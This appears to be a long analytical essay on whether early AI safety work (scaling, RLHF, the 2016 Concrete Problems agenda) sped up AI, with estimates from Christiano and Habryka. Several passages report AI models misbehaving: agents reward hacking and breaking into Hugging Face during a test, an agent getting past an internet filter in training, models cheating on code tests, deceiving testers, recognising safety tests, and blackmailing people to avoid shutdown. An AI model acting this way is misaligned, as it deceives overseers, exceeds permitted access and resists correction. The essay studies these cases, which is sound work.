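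*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists who did what, and much of the list supports the critics. Amodei "designed and led the research". Seven people built the large models and the software to train them, and four of them (Amodei, Tom Brown, Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu) belong to the founding cohort. But Radford first showed that a language model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and Ilya Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling such models. Neither came to the idea through safety work. Irving and Christiano appear only in the acknowledgements, for early discussions of scaling.

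### The recipe, and a mistake in it

The scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a model as expensive as GPT-3 would work. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had fitted a power law in which each doubling of a model's parameters cuts its loss by 5%. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, or nearly seven doublings, so the power law predicted a loss about 30% lower, given enough data and training.

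Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a computing budget, and recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. They advised a developer with ten times the computing to make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces models such as GPT-3 to that advice.

The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing means about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same computing as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on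 a wide range of tests.

According to the DeepMind team, developers had been making models larger without adding training data. Rivals had apparently copied OpenAI's approach, including this mistake. This is good evidence that the work influenced competitors, as the critics say. It also means that for about two years those competitors got less from their computing power than they could have.

### How far ahead was OpenAI?

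The post claims that no other company was prepared to train language models on this scale, but the GPT-3 paper cites models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The post also says that training on a library-sized collection of text was unheard of, but Google had already trained its 11-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). That was more than three times as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and it took about a tenth of the computing.

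With GPT-3, OpenAI had a roughly tenfold lead in both model size and computing. The largest models of this type had grown from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion in about a year, an elevenfold increase. If that rate had continued, another company would have reached GPT-3's size about a year after OpenAI did. This estimate is crude, partly because GPT-2, which the safety circle had helped to build, had encouraged some of that growth.

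Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). This was more than two years before the OpenAI paper, so OpenAI did not discover the basic regularity either. Anyone could have read the Baidu paper and drawn the same conclusion, but acting on it required an organisation willing to spend the money.

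Hao's best evidence is about that willingness. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing and train one giant model. Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and the big Chinese companies treated large language models as one more research project. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received $1 billion for a technology without clearly explaining its uses. She concludes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, could have started the boom.

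If she is right, the wait without OpenAI might have been much longer than a year. But her reporting also shows that GPT-3 was not enough to start a race, because executives elsewhere mostly ignored it. They reacted to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nearly two years after Amodei's group left. The group had built much of the technology behind ChatGPT, but other people decided to release it.

### Irving's memo

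DeepMind needed more convincing than most, because Demis Hassabis doubted that language was a route to intelligence. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about him, Hassabis picks up a glass and argues that nobody can learn what weight is just by reading about it. His original business plan for DeepMind listed "language is intelligence expressed" among the field's influential mistakes. According to a review of the book, DeepMind underestimated the scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind.

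Irving moved to DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. According to Hao, he soon circulated a memo he had brought with him. It argued for the benefits of larger language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", that training on language alone could be enough to produce very general intelligence. Irving had a safety reason to want such models, since debate needs systems that can argue. But if the memo had any effect, it encouraged OpenAI's main competitor to take up OpenAI's most productive idea.

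It is hard to say how much the memo mattered. Hao credits GPT-3, which came out the following year, with persuading DeepMind to put more resources into language models. The memo, from a new colleague, may have made people there more receptive to that idea, but they would have seen GPT-3 anyway.

### The defence

The argument that progress would have come anyway is strongest for the ideas and weakest for the money. Christiano and others have defended the early work on two other grounds.

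One defense of the early work is that safety researchers need capable models. Christiano has since admitted that he expected methods like debate to begin working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not go well until models were stronger than GPT-3. So he was right that the research needed better models, but safety researchers could have worked on other things while others built them. Christiano considers this the most convincing argument that the early work had little benefit.

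The other defence is that early scaling reduces what researchers call an overhang. If AI developers hold back for several years while chips keep getting better and cheaper, the hardware for a very large model will already exist when someone finally decides to build one. AI may then advance in a year as far as it would otherwise have advanced in five. Scaling early makes later progress more gradual, which gives people more time to adapt at each stage. Christiano thought it would be much safer for the first AI able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer that already spends billions can't suddenly increase its spending a hundredfold.

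Critics reply that the supply of chips isn't fixed. When OpenAI needed more, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia increased production, so early scaling also led to some of the hardware for later scaling. This reply has some support, because spending on AI computing was still growing fast in late 2026, as Anthropic's own commitments show. If early scaling made later growth gentler, the effect is hard to see, though it may still exist, since nobody can observe how steep the growth would have been after a slower start.

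### Ten billion dollars

In early 2023 Christiano publicly defended his work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where many safety researchers write, disputed his account. Their exchange is unusual because both men gave numerical estimates of the harm.

Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at that point. He thought a company could do nearly as well by training a model to imitate good answers, and that someone would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

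When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka showed how he had reached it:

1. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting what large companies spent internally.
2. He thought this could vary by about 50% from year to year, which is $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. He attributed half of that variation to whether new products took off, which is $50 billion to $125 billion.
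4. ChatGPT would therefore have to account for 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had objected that if people credited every important event with so much investment, the total would far exceed the actual variation. He later corrected his statistics, which helped Habryka's case. Independent effects add up by their squares, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²). Each would explain only 1% of the variance.

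Christiano also realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. An extra $10 billion is only 2% to 5% of Habryka's total, and Christiano was happy to accept that. They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra investment would bring AGI. If AI progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% to 5% more of it would bring AGI forward by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano expected diminishing returns, so he put the effect of one year's increase at less than a week. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

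Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted hastened AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of the money went to companies trying to build AGI and less to ordinary applications. Multiplying the one to two and a half weeks by three to five gives about 3 to 13 weeks, so this assumption accounts for most of the gap. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

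| Whose estimate | What would not have happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days to powerful AI |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks to AGI |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks to AGI |
| The Effective Altruism Forum post | The existence of OpenAI | At least a few years to a product like ChatGPT |

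Christiano based his figure for himself on what he called a wild guess. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not the top ten, and guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of three years is about three days.

Adding up such figures doesn't give the effect of the whole safety circle, because each is based on the assumption that the person's colleagues carried on and filled the gap. If Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and the others had all refused to build GPT-3 together, fewer people could have taken over, and the delay would have been longer than the sum of the individual delays. The post's "few years" does apply to an organisation, but its author offers it as a guess, and it concerns a chatbot, which other developers might have followed with rapid progress towards AGI.

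### What later events say about the numbers

Within weeks, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%.

Christiano had argued that people were underestimating language models and would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have caused the same excitement on its own, releasing ChatGPT moved the boom forward by at most that long, and AGI probably by less. This is a good argument for a figure near Christiano's, but only for the decision to release ChatGPT. GPT-4 came from the same company and built on the same research, so its release date doesn't indicate how much later the boom would have come without GPT-3 or RLHF.

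The hardest point to settle was whether something simpler could have replaced RLHF. Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and saw only modest differences. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. People guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he thought its behaviour showed that a chatbot trained that way couldn't succeed commercially. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The chatbot was poor evidence for either side because so little was known about how Microsoft had trained it.

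Developers have since found simpler methods that work, such as Direct Preference Optimization. This only partly supports Christiano's view that RLHF was replaceable, because that method built on years of RLHF research.

Habryka had also argued that no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. DeepMind did train its Sparrow chatbot with RLHF in 2022, but DeepMind researchers had co-written the original 2017 paper and the company had since hired Irving, so it was hardly an independent case. John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with ChatGPT, was no more independent, because he had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Christiano thought Schulman would have built something equally good regardless, while Habryka thought Schulman might have held back if someone had warned him forcefully about the commercial effect.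 The early adopters of RLHF at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all included people who cared about safety, so nobody knows how long a company without such people would have taken to adopt it.

Christiano wrote that the strongest argument that the safety circle had done harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models in the first place. He thought the argument about RLHF was weaker. The GPT-3 paper's author list and the tenfold jump in size support him. If the rough estimate that another company would have needed a year to catch up is close to right, scaling brought large language models forward by more than either man thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward.

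### What a lost week costs

Even if people agreed on how many weeks the early work sped up AI, they still wouldn't know whether it did more harm than good, because losing a week can do a lot of harm or very little. Christiano thought that the public waking up to AI a week earlier was not very harmful, and possibly beneficial, because so few people were doing anything about the risks in 2018.

His argument depends on what makes the safety field grow. If people join it because AI is becoming impressive, then speeding up AI also brings them in sooner, and the world loses a week from the early years, when little was happening. If the field grows at its own pace, the world instead loses a week just before AGI, when many more people are working on safety. McAleese's estimates support Christiano here, because they suggest that most technical researchers arrived around or after the release of ChatGPT.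 But some kinds of preparation, such as passing laws, don't speed up when companies train models faster. In September 2026 Amodei pleaded for "an extra year or two" of alignment research, which implies that he now thinks time is very valuable.

The safety benefits are even harder to convert into weeks. Human feedback made GPT-3 invent fewer facts and gave researchers a way to study reward hacking in language models. Neither result shows that a system more capable than people would be safe, and nobody has a good estimate of how much either one reduced the chance of a catastrophe. People could measure the scaling work's effect on AI progress in parameters and dollars, which may make the harm look more certain than the benefit. Still, someone who believes the benefit was larger has to rely mostly on what the research might lead to.

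### Did Anthropic start a race or improve one?

The founders intended from the start to build frontier models. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the group felt it was "on a clock", because the scaling laws meant that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive. They might have lost the chance to compete if they had waited.

Anthropic can't have started the race of early 2023, because it had held back its first version of Claude and released nothing until March of that year. But the following month, a leaked pitch to investors described a planned model ten times more capable than the best then available, which would cost $1 billion over 18 months. In July 2023 Anthropic offered a model that could process about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it released an early system that could operate a computer by itself, before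 its main competitors did. The Effective Altruism Forum post concedes that none of these was a major advance beyond what others could do. Still, they show that Anthropic was competing on capability as well as on safety.

Amodei answers that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. The spread of the safety frameworks and Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators support his argument. A safety organisation that sold nothing could have proposed the same measures, but it would have put less commercial pressure on OpenAI.

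A company that others imitate can also keep the standard low. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic opposed that part, arguing that nobody yet knew the best safety practices and that the law should instead punish companies after a disaster. Critics replied that other industries already have well-tested methods of managing risk. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor with qualified support, but the governor vetoed it. The next year Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for rules focused on transparency. Anthropic has supported more regulation than some of its competitors wanted, but less than many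 safety advocates did.

The clearest evidence that competition weakens safety is in the companies' own policies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have included exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. Each additional company at the frontier, including Anthropic, makes these exceptions easier to invoke. Without Anthropic, some of its researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI and built similar models there, so the total amount of talent might have been much the same, but OpenAI would have had one fewer close rival.

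On the evidence so far, Anthropic has probably increased the pressure to move fast more than it has raised safety standards. Rivals have copied its easier safety measures, but they have also had to keep up with its models. This balance could change if a company gives up a long lead for the sake of safety and others follow.

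## Was the main payoff people and institutions, or technical results?

The early work produced both methods and experienced people, and those who know it best disagree about which mattered more. The case for people is that several ideas from 2016 have no obvious place in the training of language models, while members of the founding cohort lead a company, research teams and the scientific work of a government institute. The case for technical results is that RLHF became standard and later methods build on it. Christiano thinks the two can't be separated. Some critics think neither mattered much, because talented people would have joined the field anyway, or because the agendas drew them to easy problems instead of hard ones.

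### The list of 2016, five years on

Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, later helped revise its list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which they wrote with Hendrycks and Carlini in 2021, replaced the five problems with four broad areas. Robustness means coping with rare events and deliberate attacks, monitoring means noticing hazards, and alignment covers the choice and pursuit of goals. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as weak computer security.

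| Problem in 2016 | Place in the 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | One of four sections on alignment |
| Reward hacking | "Proxy gaming", under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No heading, though parts appear under monitoring and alignment |
| Safe exploration | No heading |
| Distributional shift | Half of robustness, and parts of monitoring |

The new list shows where two of the original authors thought researchers should now spend their time, though a missing heading doesn't prove that an idea failed. The list also included abilities that appear in models unexpectedly, as when GPT-3 learned some arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that large research groups scan their models for dangerous abilities. Barnes, whom they thanked for her comments, started her evaluation team the following year.

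### What current practice owes to each proposal

To reduce side effects, Amodei and colleagues had considered limiting an agent's empowerment, which measures in bits how many distinguishable futures its actions can bring about. A robot that can leave a paperclip in any of 1,024 places has 10 bits of empowerment, because 2^10 is 1,024. A robot that can press a button to cut the power to a million homes has only one bit, because its only options are to press it or not. A simple penalty on empowerment would therefore penalize the first robot ten times as much as the second. It might also reward a robot for smashing a vase, since that removes the option of breaking it later.

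The safeguards that AI companies emphasised in 2025 and 2026 were mostly filters, access limits, monitoring, and training on examples of good and bad behaviour. None of these needs a general measure of impact. On the public evidence, this line of work led to little, though companies keep much of their training private and one may still use such a penalty. The problem has grown, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, much as the imaginary robot knocked over a vase while crossing a room.

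On safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Pretraining is closer to the book, because a language model can learn a lot about dangers from text before it acts. They also suggested training an agent on expert demonstrations first, then limiting how far it strays from them as it explores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in that order, but it had introduced the penalty for drift to protect the model's writing, so the similarity may not be due to the paper's influence. Harm during learning became a practical worry again once models could use tools. The agent that got past OpenAI's internet filter in September 2026 did so during a training run.

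On reward hacking, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was better at predicting failures than at preventing them. It warned that a learned reward function might give absurdly high scores to some bad outputs, and Stiennon's team measured this four years later. It also suggested hiding from an agent how its reward is calculated, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked out within hours how their benchmark generated the answers it would accept.

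Another suggestion was the trip wire, a weakness that developers deliberately leave open and monitor to see whether an agent exploits it. Coding tasks with no honest solution work in a similar way. Amodei and colleagues added that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic encountered a version of that problem when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its safety tests as tests.

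The clearest technical follow-up was in scalable oversight. Under the name "supervised reward learning", Amodei and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the reward, then using its predictions whenever the real reward was impractical to obtain. They wanted to begin with simple control tasks in which the agent saw its reward in only 10% of attempts, then move on to Atari games. A year later, Amodei and Christiano were training Atari agents with a reward model learned from human comparisons. The idea was not entirely new in 2016, since the paper cited a 2014 study that had already used human feedback this way.

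For distributional shift, they reviewed methods from statistics. Suppose accented speech makes up 1% of a recogniser's training clips but 20% of what its users say. Developers can weight each clip x by

w(x) = p*(x) / p_0(x)

where p* is how common such clips are in use and p_0 is how common they are in training. Each accented clip then counts 20 times, and each of the others about 0.81 times. If there are only a few accented clips, their quirks dominate the result, and if there are none, there is nothing to weight. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which developers often can't check.

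Amodei and colleagues also mentioned training on many kinds of data at once, which one of them had found useful in speech recognition. Pretraining does this on an enormous scale, but companies adopted it mainly to make models more capable, and it hasn't made them fully reliable on unusual inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that driving systems with petabytes of data still coped badly with rare scenes, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. In early 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* still listed adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a model, among the challenges that nobody had fully solved.

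Impact penalties seem to have had little lasting effect, but the same isn't true of the early technical work as a whole. Working on the less-used ideas didn't reliably turn people into leaders either. For example, four of the eight people who built DeepMind's gridworlds have no confirmed current post.

### Failures outside the model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with failures of real products and found that the causes often lay with companies and users rather than the model.

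In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The crash looks at first like unsafe exploration, since Uber was using public roads to collect data for a system it expected to make mistakes. It also resembles the gridworld with an absent supervisor, because the operator was looking at a phone, but Uber's managers could review what operators did during test drives and rarely did.

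A Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016 when the car failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. Safety theorists had studied whether an agent would let people interrupt it. This car would have let its driver take over, but he had come to rely on its automation and did not react in time.

Raji and Dobbe also objected to calling every harm to outsiders a side effect. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. A company may knowingly profit from a product that harms other people. A better objective function won't help in that case, because the designer already has the objective they want.

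A few chosen cases can't show how common such failures are, but the Hugging Face attack fits the argument well. OpenAI had given its agents many impossible tasks and, as far as METR could tell, had left the check for cheating switched off. The agents were still reward hacking, so the 2016 vocabulary describes part of what happened. The rest was carelessness, which a better reward model can't fix. Because an outside investigator can expose carelessness, the attack strengthens the case for institutions, although the 2016 list didn't include a call for any.

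### How much did RLHF achieve?

At least one prominent doubter changed his mind about RLHF. Hassabis had thought that DeepMind's plan to train Sparrow with RLHF seemed too easy to work. He later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," according to *What just happened?* (2026) by Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then on governance at OpenAI.

Leike has made a larger claim for the methods that grew out of it. In *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, he recalled being nervous earlier that year, when companies were using far more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests that scored its code, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He sent his colleagues at Anthropic a worried memo, which he later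 said had not aged well.

He changed his mind mostly because of Anthropic's automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. His colleagues had reduced the rate of behaviour such as blackmail to almost zero using only some example answers, some prompts for reinforcement learning and some synthetic data for reward modelling. These are refinements of the methods OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

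The audits may make the models look better behaved than they are, however, since Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. Leike thinks this recognition explains little of the overall progress, and says Anthropic found and removed a source of it before releasing Opus 4.5. But in 2026 newer Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests, so good audit scores did not mean the models would behave well everywhere.

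Some of the credit may also belong to pretraining. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, AI once learned mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody knew how to teach such a system human values. Garriga-Alonso, a former Redwood researcher, told Transformer that models trained on human writing now understand those values "fairly innately". This would help explain why research on toy environments carried over so poorly. It would also mean that the biggest help came from a change in how companies built AI, not from a safety method.

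Understanding values is different from acting on them, though. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that sociopaths know what is right without being inclined to do it. Leike says Anthropic could quite easily make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. If so, pretraining does little to determine how a model behaves, and developers depend on later training of the kind Christiano's team developed to shape that behavior.

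Ngo objects that a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done nearly all of this work. He is right that RLHF served both safety and capability. Because a method can both reduce harm and sell products, its popularity with companies is weak evidence of how much safety it provides. Leike himself says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models do.

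### Learning by building

Christiano thinks RLHF was worth developing even if it isn't the final answer, because fields usually progress by solving one real problem at a time, and researchers have to build the basic solution before they can see how it fails. He argues that much of the earlier work on alignment was needed only if learning from human judgements required an impractical number of them. Once his team had shown that it didn't, researchers could concentrate on what human judgements get wrong and create realistic examples of those failures, such as a model that misleads the person rating it.

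Christiano also argues that people who take an idea from theory to a working system learn how to do it again, even if the next idea is quite different. He traces one of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this point. Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice, and Christiano replies that people can build complicated things in small steps, because most engineering difficulties can be solved by repeated trial. He says some of the plans Yudkowsky rejects are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

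The careers of several researchers fit this argument. Wu, Ouyang and Leike had all worked on RLHF before they trained models to write critiques, and Irving led OpenAI's first language-model experiments with it before testing similar methods at DeepMind. Rohin Shah's account of Google DeepMind suggests that practical skill, which researchers can't learn from papers alone, still matters. He told Wiblin that a production model is a single set of weights that has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, so a change intended to improve safety can violate constraints that nobody was thinking about. Shah and Farquhar say his team now puts more effort into "landing things in production".

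But interpretability developed without RLHF, so practising simple alignment methods is not the only way to build expertise. Ngo writes that RLHF's defenders justified it as a first step towards the "next thing" in scalable oversight, and that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." In his view, Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI, without designing a principled way for people to verify the AI's checks.

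That is a little harsh, since critiques do help people find flaws, but Leike's evidence matches Ngo's on the central point. Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks where nobody can score the answer reliably, and made little progress. Their best guess was that the tasks for which they had correct answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so their methods had little to add. Christiano's argument explains why his team's experience ought to be useful later, but most of the later methods that would prove it have yet to work.

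Shah is more hopeful than Christiano. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that ordinary methods like those companies already use will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. Christiano stands by his early work but thinks the industry is not on track. They disagree more about how much work remains after RLHF than about whether RLHF was useful.

### Did the teams train people or choose them?

The case for people as the main payoff depends partly on whether the early teams taught them safety research or hired people who would have done it anyway. Amodei, Schulman and Olah were established researchers before the agendas existed, so their involvement shows that the subject could attract good researchers but is not evidence that it could train new ones.

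Jeffrey Wu is a better example of someone the teams helped to train. He moved from human feedback and critiques to interpretability while at OpenAI, then took that experience to Anthropic. Very few employers at the time offered experience in both.

Ngo's memories of DeepMind offer some more support. When he arrived in 2018, few people there took AGI seriously, so the safety team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without a conventional machine-learning background. Any of them who went on to do empirical safety research probably learned much of it on the job. This is one person's recollection, though, and he doesn't say what became of these hires.

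His own career is a less encouraging example. In 2019 he worked with Leike and Martic on training simulated characters to follow spoken or written-style instructions, and says he was very unproductive because he felt alienated from the work. He joined OpenAI in 2021, in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power. An employer that attracts people for those reasons may gain good researchers without making them better.

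The teams also taught skills that were not specific to safety. Around 2021 Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as partly an alignment project, since a model that looks things up might be more honest. This helped attract Wu, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, who cared about alignment. A colleague later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". What the WebGPT team learned about building an assistant was useful for both safety research and ChatGPT, OpenAI's most successful product.

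It's hard to tell from career histories whether a team trained people to do safety research or selected people who would have done it anyway. A better test would compare people a team barely accepted with people it barely rejected, and count how many in each group were doing safety research five years later.

### The streetlight

The most pessimistic answer is that the agendas attracted people and trained them for the wrong work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

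He imagines two newcomers. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she has made no progress, and moves into governance. Bob studies debate, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. His funders can see the results, but nobody can easily measure whether his work has made humanity safer. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

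In Wentworth's account, companies make a similar choice between theories. A lab head called Sam wants to win the race to AGI and consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while Paul's, read generously, sometimes allows racing. Sam makes a distorted version of Paul's theory the company's official view and keeps racing. Wentworth calls the story hypothetical, but he plainly has OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Christiano in mind.

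He also thinks the field recruits the wrong people. Many came through effective altruism student clubs, and he believes the hard problems require roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate. He has tried to train people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, the field's growth is not much of an achievement.

Wentworth says openly that he isn't trying to prove that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and he refers readers elsewhere for that argument. He also admits that the selection process he describes would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones, so the popularity of tractable work doesn't show whether it addresses the right problems. A hostile reviewer, writing below his essay, says he is wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in the MATS training programme, and that much of what he criticises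 is a sensible preference for problems where people can make progress. A more favourable reviewer found his account of recruitment insightful but thought curiosity could lead to good research too.

The history partly supports him. He could point to debate, which is still experimental after eight years, and to the effort that went into sparse autoencoders. RLHF fits his story less well, because the problem looked easy mainly after Christiano's team had solved it.

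The related claim that the talent would have arrived anyway is strongest for the years after ChatGPT, when AI was attracting people and the number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled. It is weaker for earlier years, when only a handful of people worked on interpretability and a few small teams were learning to train models on human feedback. Without those teams, many later researchers might still have joined the field, but they would have had fewer people to teach them.
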